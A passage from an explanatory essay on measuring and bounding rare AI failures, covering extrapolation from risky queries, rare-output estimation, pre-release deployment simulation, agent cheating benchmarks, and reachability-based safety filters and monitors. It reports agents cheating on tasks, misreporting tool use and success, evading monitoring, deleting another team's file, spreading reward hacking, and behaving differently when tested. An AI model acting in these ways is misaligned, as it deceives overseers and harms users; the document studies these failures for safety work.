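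If the judge wrongly approves at most a share ε of all cases, the true failure rate is at most α + ε. But to estimate ε, the operator needs a sample of cases where somebody knows the truth. These will tend to be easier than the cases where the operator needs the judge, so the two groups are not exchangeable.

The problem is much smaller for properties that remain easy to check however capable the agent is, because a wider capability gap doesn't make their labels worse. For example, a clerk can compare the account that received a refund with the account on the order, even if the clerk couldn't have done the rest of the agent's work. The number of labels is still a limit, since a bound of one failure in a million would take almost a million labelled runs.

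## Rare harmful replies: forecasting large deployments from small tests

Many systems handle a million requests soon after release, but few operators can label a million test runs beforehand. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gives no harmful replies in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, and is lower still at higher failure rates. So when a test finds no harmful replies, statisticians treat 3/n as the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

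After 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3 per cent, which allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean trials. That is three times as many as a conformal bound needs, because the operator wants to be 95 per cent sure of the actual rate, not just right on average. The rule also shows what a test of a given size is likely to catch. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, graded about 100,000 replies from each of several OpenAI models. A failure with a true rate of 0.003 per cent had a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in each model's sample.

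Counting failures discards information, however. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query may get a harmful reply only once in 100 tries. A test that samples one reply per query will probably record that query as safe.

### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, make use of these near misses. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a reply to it will be harmful. The method then extrapolates from the riskiest test queries to the still riskier ones that a larger deployment will contain:

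1. Estimate p for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share of the queries scored at least that high. The share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share, plotted against the score.
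5. Extend the line to a share of, say, 1/100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. Suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of queries have a p of at least 0.001 and the riskiest 0.1 per cent have a p of at least 0.01. If p kept rising tenfold each time the queries became ten times rarer, it would reach 1 for one query in 100,000 and an impossible 10 for one in a million. The score has no upper limit, so the line can keep rising, and every score converts back to a probability below 1.

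The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the chance that the largest score exceeds ψ is

1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)

and μ and β are constants. For high scores ε is small, so this chance is close to ε itself, and its logarithm is −(ψ − μ)/β, a straight line in ψ. The chance that the largest of k scores exceeds a high ψ is about k times the chance for a single score, which shifts the line without changing its slope. The share of queries that score above ψ, written S(ψ), therefore satisfies

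log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ + b, and

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last formula, which does not follow from the step before it. This error would change the forecast in the example below from 0.13 to 0.99.

In practice there is a shortcut, because every tenfold increase in n along the line multiplies −log p by the same factor. In the example, −log₁₀ p falls from 3 to 2 between the first two rows, so the factor is 2/3.

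| Share of queries | −log₁₀ p | p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.01 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.89 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 0.26 | Forecast |

If a developer asked each of the ten riskiest test queries once, all ten replies would be harmless about 97 per cent of the time. But a deployment of 100,000 queries would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one query that produces a harmful reply at least 13 per cent of the time.

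The forecast depends heavily on the few data points it is based on. If the riskiest 0.1 per cent of queries reached 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would rise to 0.29. If they reached only 0.005, it would fall to 0.04.

### Forecasts against 90,000 held-out queries

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give one specific harmful reply to each query. A program can calculate this probability from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

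They compared the method with a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries and so predicts extremes from typical behaviour. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

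An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50, and 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. Since the average error was 1.7, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still below 0.02 in absolute terms. The average log error fell from about 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

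The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance. The line through the top ten gave forecasts that were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

The last row of the table covers a risk that the worst query alone does not reveal. If 100,000 queries each have a p of one in 100,000, any given user is unlikely to get a harmful reply, but the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

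The probability of a single fixed reply is a poor measure of harm, because the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, partly because the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error on this scale. In some cases no test query had a p above 0.5 but a later query did, and the method predicted this 75 per cent of the time. Sampling 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries produces 100,000 replies, as many as a deployment of 100,000 queries would. The method therefore reduces sampling only if the deployment is larger than that, or if testers stop sampling early on queries that look safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

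They also applied the method to choices a model makes without an attacker prompting it. They wrote 100,000 standing instructions for an assistant, like those a company might use for sales or medical advice, and asked Claude multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which had the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the highest p was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. It rose to 0.14 for questions where no test instruction had made the bad answer more likely than the other, and these are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also act differently when it has tools than when it chooses an answer from a list.

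Every test drew its evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't cover users who change their habits or attackers who search for weaknesses. The largest deployments tested were about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. That seems optimistic, because nobody can check whether the line stays straight that far. With 1,000 test queries, the ten points used to fit the line span a single factor of ten, and a billion queries lie another six factors of ten away.

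### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

Extrapolating from the riskiest queries works only if some of them come measurably close to a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that use the model's internal workings instead. The task, which they call low-probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when that property is too rare for random sampling to find. The methods start with the model and an exact description of how its inputs arise.

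Wu and Hilton worked with language models of one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. Each model received random text of a certain kind, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, and output its most likely next token. The task was to estimate how often one particular token would come out. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

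Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target token, then corrects for sampling them too often. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than it really is, each success with it counts as one thousandth of a success. This correction makes the estimate right on average. But if the search finds no input that produces the token, the estimate is zero, the same as after an ordinary test in which the token never appeared.

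Activation extrapolation needs no example of the failure. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The best method of this type in the study, quadratic logit decomposition, records the final activations for a set of random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

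Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton still want more work on methods like activation extrapolation, because developers could use them to train a model to have a lower estimated probability of failure without first finding an input that causes the failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. The method scores a population of artificial activations by how close the target token is to ranking first. It discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest, varies the copies slightly, and repeats this with a higher threshold until the target token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If one in ten survived each of nine rounds,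 the estimate would be one in a billion.

On the same small models and the same range of probabilities, the new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered, and some were far too low. Quadratic logit decomposition was consistently too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Which one is better depends on what each kind of error costs. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

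p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty on this measure is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The consistently high method scores better under this scoring. When Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions about equally, the new method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. Someone deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept should therefore prefer the method that overestimates, while someone who must investigate every alarm might prefer the new method.

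The loss also becomes infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite.

A single token from a four-layer model is very different from a harmful paragraph. Parulekar and Liu point to a method by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to the harmful-paragraph case. For a fixed query, the method alters a model's activations so that the model produces harmful replies more often, then weights the results to recover the original probability. This could supply the elicitation probabilities that the extrapolation needs with much less compute than repeated sampling.

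### Forecasts checked after release

All of these tests used data the researchers already had. OpenAI's 2026 paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared forecasts with what the company's models did after release. The team took recent conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements and, after the release, in real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the procedure since the release.

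Most forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In 13 cases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 7 times.

On average, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better than assuming they would match its predecessor's, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was closer for 8 of those. It is therefore most useful for behaviours whose rates change, but a developer can't know beforehand which those will be.

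The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for when a model uses its web browser to do a sum and then behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. They estimate that changes in what users asked would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold.

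The simulation only counts failures, so the limit of 3/n applies to it too. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for it, which is again importance sampling.

Outsiders can run a version of the test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found that this version's forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat is mostly short chats and contains little that resembles an agent's work.

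Simulating an agent also means simulating its tools, since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to generate the tools' responses for coding agents within OpenAI. When that model could consult the original run, a copy of the code, and records of past tool calls, another model did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks in simulation also gave rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real runs.

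### What an average cheating rate bounds

For agents, the most prominent failure rates come from tests that a company designs and runs on many models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for 20 models, from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

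Such an average does limit how often a model can have cheated in any one scenario. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios adds up to 20 percentage points, so its rate in any one scenario can't have been above 20 per cent. It may have cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the others. Claude Opus 5.5's average of 4.1 per cent is high enough to allow cheating in every run of one scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, because its average was above 60 per cent, which is the most it could have been if the model had cheated in only 15.

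These limits apply to the actual runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If none of the five runs fails, the true failure rate for that variant could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Averaging over scenarios narrows the range, but for Claude Opus 5.5 it still runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

The average also gives each scenario the same weight, whereas an operator's agent may spend all its time on tasks like the worst one. It treats a harmless shortcut and a deleted file alike, and it can't bound the rate in a different setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on cybersecurity exercises, in which 37.1 per cent of the successful runs involved cheating. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from one such benchmark and in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Strict instructions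 not to cheat cut the rate from 33 to 8.5 per cent overall, but increased it for four of the models.

Models may behave better or worse in real use than in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. In contrast, a tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in one environment, but in 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

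Operators can count common failures directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each turned up in about 2 per cent of sessions. With about 170 cases of each, the statistical uncertainty is only a few tenths of a percentage point. Recognising the cases is harder. When a grading program flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice at first took the flags for bugs in the grader, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. Closer inspection showed that the code used different numbers from those the model had reported. If the count misses such cases, the forecast will be too low.

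When agents can see each other's work, their failures are no longer independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A thousand runs without a failure by agents working alone therefore do not support an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate of the same agents in a team. For teams, the operator would have to count each team's whole run as one trial, which leaves far fewer trials for the same effort.

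Fitting a line to the tracker's ten worst scenarios wouldn't forecast rarer failures, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios instead of sampling them from real work, and five repeats can't distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from zero. An operator could instead draw 1,000 tasks at random from an agent's own records and rerun each one 100 times with simulated tools. Those 100,000 runs may be affordable for a refund agent that makes a few tool calls per case, but probably not for a coding agent that works for hours on each task.

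## A language model at the wheel: reachability analysis

An observer who knows how the world responds to each action can sometimes calculate a bound instead of counting failures. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Under full braking, it takes 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. No driver can stop in time if the wall is 30 metres away, but at 50 metres a driver still can by braking fully within the next half-second. Both conclusions follow from the car's speed, its brakes and its distance from the wall, so they don't require predicting what the driver will do.

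Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that deals with such questions. It starts from a failure set, the states that count as failure, and determines which other states can or must lead to failure.

### Two claims about the same wall

When the wall is 50 metres away, some of the driver's actions would lead to a crash, but the driver can still avoid one. People easily confuse the claim that a crash is avoidable with the claim that no action leads to one, and the two need different calculations.

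To check whether any action leads to failure, an analyst computes the forward reachable set, which contains every state that some sequence of actions could produce. If the car can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second every second, it covers at most 21.5 metres in the next second, so it cannot hit the wall in that time. In three seconds it could cover 73.5 metres, so a crash is possible. The claim that a chess program can't upset the board is also a claim about which states are reachable.

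To check whether a crash is still avoidable, the analyst computes the safe set, which contains every state from which at least one course of action avoids the failure set permanently. For this car, these are the states where the distance to the wall is at least v²/10, where v is the speed. A car in the safe set can still crash, since a driver who has fallen asleep will hit the wall from any distance.

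A safety filter is a program that guarantees the system stays in the safe set. It checks each action before it takes effect and overrides any that would take the system out of the set. Suppose the filter checks ten times a second and the wall is 42.5 metres away. Holding the speed for a tenth of a second would bring the car to 40.5 metres from the wall, which is still safe, so the filter allows it. Another tenth of a second would bring the car to 38.5 metres, which is not safe, so the filter brakes, and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

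The filter works equally well for a learner, a racing driver and someone who wants to crash. A wider capability gap doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the filter models the physics correctly and the driver can't disconnect it from the brakes.

### The value function

For most systems, there is no simple formula like v²/10. The general method starts with a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. For the car, it is the distance to the wall. The safety value function is

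V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does its best to keep away from failure. With the wall 50 metres away, V is 10, because a driver who brakes at once stops 10 metres short. With the wall 30 metres away, V is −10, because the car would need another 10 metres. The safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. The rest form the backward reachable set, from which failure is unavoidable.

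The value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The smallest margin from now on is either the current one or a later one, and the best action makes the smallest later margin as large as possible. A computer can find V by setting it equal to ℓ everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. The method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the equation that V satisfies in continuous time.

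Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, state the filter rule with a small margin ε to allow for errors in V:

- if V(f(s, a)) ≥ ε for the proposed action a, carry it out;
- otherwise, switch to the policy that keeps V as high as possible.

The calculation needs a correct f and a manageable number of states. If a computer divides each variable into 100 steps, three variables give a million cells to fill in, but ten give 10²⁰.

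### Neural networks that give collision advice

Aircraft collision avoidance is a standard test case because engineers know how aircraft move. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) lists the five pieces of advice it can give: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft electronics, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that there is one network for each combination of the previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance between the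 aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

A network might give bad advice for some combination of inputs that nobody has tried. Verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a region, for instance that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

A verifier can't try every input, so it calculates with ranges. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass x on unchanged, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1, which is correct but too wide to be useful. Better verifiers bound each neuron by a formula in x, so the formulas cancel when one neuron is subtracted from the other. If the result is still too wide, the verifier picks a neuron that could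 be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. Each split can double the number of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons.

Early attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that allows 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The contest had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, up from eight teams and 25 sets in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers developed in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

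Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, so a verifier's claim to have proved something is only as reliable as its code. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

The networks are also much smaller than language models, which have billions of parameters. The largest has 138 million, but some of its properties cover only a change to a single pixel. The vision transformers, whose design is closest to that of a language model, have about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The contest's one language task uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and its inputs are sentences that another, unverified network has already turned into numbers.

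Proving that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that the aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they move after the advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether the networks' advice could lead to one. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight, and still found the system unsafe. Since these assumptions make collisions easier to avoid, the finding is strong evidence against that prototype. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) found that two simplified open-source systems, modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family, were safe.

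These studies had to analyse the networks because they were about what one particular controller would do. A filter can work without any analysis of the controller. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, apply such a filter to a language model that steers a robot. The model writes a plan of several moves. The filter uses recordings of the robot's past movements to calculate a region that must contain the robot after each move. If a region overlaps an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot falls back on an earlier safe plan. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model, but it does assume that the robot can brake to a stop within a known number of steps, that it senses every obstacle, that the obstacles stay still, and that the recordings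 are sufficient to establish limits on how the robot can move.

### ReGuard

A customer's next message is too unpredictable to bound in this way, unlike a robot's movements. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small language model to estimate the safe set from text descriptions alone. Their filter, ReGuard, can take over from another language model when that model proposes a dangerous action.

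In the main test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles towards a goal. At each step, the agent reads a description of the car's position, its heading and its distances to the obstacles and road edges, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge. The car can't stop, so the agent can't keep it safe by refusing to answer.

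ReGuard is a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and normally a higher score means that the token is more likely. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model so that the score of each answer, Q(s, a), estimates the safety value after giving that answer. If the highest score is negative, the model estimates that no answer can prevent a failure. During training in the simulator, each score moves towards

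(1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

where s′ is the next state and γ is 0.99. This is the Bellman equation with a little extra weight on the immediate margin, which makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. For driving, the researchers added a term for reaching the goal. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card.

In the test below, each system chose every move itself.

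| System choosing the moves | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard, working from text, did nearly as well as a filter with the exact coordinates. Some failures in both rows may have been unavoidable, since a run can start outside the safe set. The two GPT models had no training on this track, so their results don't show how well a language model could drive. Newer models might do much better.

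ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover. Its predictions of which states were safe closely matched those of the filter given the true state, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99. But its true negative rate was only 0.56, so it would have let through 44 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery driving would fail. A better driver might have recovered from some of these states, but the predictions need to be right about ReGuard's driving because ReGuard is the system that takes over.

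The same ReGuard model then guarded three Llama models of different sizes without retraining, and achieved the highest success rate with all three. A monitor is a program that watches a running system and warns, blocks or takes over when a failure is near. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a monitor they had trained to predict whether the next move would cause a crash. The simulation stopped when that monitor raised an alarm. This gave it the lowest failure rate, but its success rate was no higher than with no monitor.

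Pairing the monitor with a recovery driver barely helped because the warnings came too late, even though that driver reached the goal 81.9 per cent of the time by itself. In the braking example, a monitor that looks a tenth of a second ahead would raise the alarm 2 metres from the wall, but the car needs 40 metres to stop.

In another version, ReGuard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by a language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, and it had to persuade the driver to carry it out. The failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, it fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. A filter that can only advise gives no guarantee, even if its advice is always right, because the driver may ignore it.

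### Eight shopping carts

Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard on a simulated shopping site, where an agent must get an overfull cart below a budget of $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, while an untrained Llama model with eight billion parameters succeeded with five. The sample is so small that seven successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 47 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

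The shopping task illustrates a safe set well because we can calculate the set exactly. Only the total at checkout counts, so the best policy is to remove the most expensive items. The value of a cart is therefore the budget minus the total price of the items left after the agent removes as many of the most expensive ones as it still can.

Suppose the cart holds two items at $20, five at $15, one at $10 and one at $5, or $130 in all. Removing the five most expensive items takes away $85 and leaves $45, so the value is 5. If the agent removes the $5 item first, it can then remove at most $70 more, which leaves $55. The value has dropped to −5, and the agent will exceed the budget whatever it does next. A monitor that looks only one step ahead would not flag the first removal, because it lowers the total.

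A few lines of code could enforce this limit perfectly, whereas ReGuard needed 150 hours of training to approximate it. Learning is worthwhile only when nobody can write down the value function, and it is then also harder to check what the model has learned.

### Why a learned value function proves nothing

The safety guarantee requires the Bellman equation to hold in every state. Training makes it hold only approximately, and only in states the simulator visited. If the model assigns +1 to a doomed state whose true value is −1, the filter lets the system enter it. A larger margin ε protects against small errors, but nobody knows how large the largest error is.

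A filtered system tends to visit the states where errors matter. The filter doesn't intervene until the estimated value is close to zero, so an agent that pushes towards its goal may spend much of its time near the edge of the safe set. A capable agent might also find states whose value the filter overestimates, as the loop attacker did with positions in Go that KataGo's network, another learned value function, overestimated.

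Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee. They note that conformal prediction could supply one afterwards, but that guarantee would only limit how often the filter fails.

A verifier can sometimes prove that a learned safe set is correct. The 2026 competition included networks that describe safe sets for nine control tasks, and the verifiers had to show that a system inside such a set always stays there. These tasks have two to six variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. ReGuard has a billion parameters, and each driving description is about 370 tokens long.

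### Harmful text as a place to avoid

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis to a language model's own text. It treats each new token as a step and looks for the point at which an offensive reply becomes inevitable. The state is the model's internal representation of the latest token. The failure set consists of texts that a classifier, trained on 58 million tweets, rates as more likely offensive than not. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks its most likely next token, so each state has only one possible continuation, and "inevitable" means that an offensive reply will follow if nobody intervenes.

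They trained a small network to estimate the lowest future margin from the current state. With Llama 2, it flagged 98.5 per cent of the replies that turned out offensive and 25 per cent of those that didn't. About 14 per cent of Llama 2's replies to one set of test prompts were offensive, and at that rate roughly six in ten alarms would be false. Across five models, the warnings came seven to ten tokens early on average.

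The filter then steers the model by trying small random changes to its internal state and keeping the one with the highest estimated value. The test used only prompts that had led to offensive replies. Steering made between 54 and 85 per cent of the new replies inoffensive, depending on the model, and beat two earlier methods on all five models. It also made the replies somewhat less coherent. For example, one included a request to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm.

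The same classifier defined the failure set and graded the results, so these figures measure how well the method avoids text that the classifier flags. A harmful instruction in polite language would fall outside this failure set. Most deployed chatbots also choose their tokens partly at random, so the same state can lead to different outcomes.

### GenCtrl

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to estimate a model's reachable set, meaning what a user can get the model to produce. The researchers choose a measurable property, such as how formal a text is, and divide its scale into N bins. They then send the model randomly chosen requests and record which bins the replies fall into.

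The guarantee extends the 3/n limit for a test without failures to several outcomes at once. The chance that m samples miss any bin with a probability of at least p is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, the number of samples must satisfy

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and must also be at least N. With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 104 samples are enough. Any bin that remains empty then has a probability below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out outputs as rare as one in a million would take about 5.3 million samples.

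"Unreachable" here therefore means rarely reached under the requests the researchers chose to sample. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't transfer to other requests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for unusual requests.

In this analysis, a model is controllable if it can reach every part of the scale from nearly any conversation opening. On formality, none of three models with three to four billion parameters was fully controllable within five turns when the user gave no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not. The models often overshot, even when the user told them how formal their last reply had been. Larger versions of Qwen3 could reach more of the scale, but the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.33 for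 random replies.

This growth with size helps a user who wants a certain style. But if more capable models can reach more outputs, the forward reachable set grows with the capability gap, which makes it harder to support a safety claim that a model can't produce something.

### File deletion and prompt injection

For language agents that use tools, the most successful approach limits what the agent can do and then calculates the worst it can still do. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, tested this on an agent that handles files. They reduced each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. Each tool call has a list of possible results, with the frequency of each taken from logs of earlier runs.

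The program considers every set of probabilities consistent with the logs, and every way of choosing among the permitted calls. It calculates the highest chance of irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. If that chance is above the limit, the program forbids a call in some situation and recalculates. Handing over to a person is always permitted and counts as safe. The result is a forward-reachability claim, with a stated confidence, that holds for any agent behind the filter.

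The logs contained no harmful episodes. A simpler method that treated the observed frequencies as exact calculated a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's program treats an untried call as if it could have the worst result on its list. It forbade only 4.2 per cent of the combinations of situation and call, and the adversarial agent could then do no harm.

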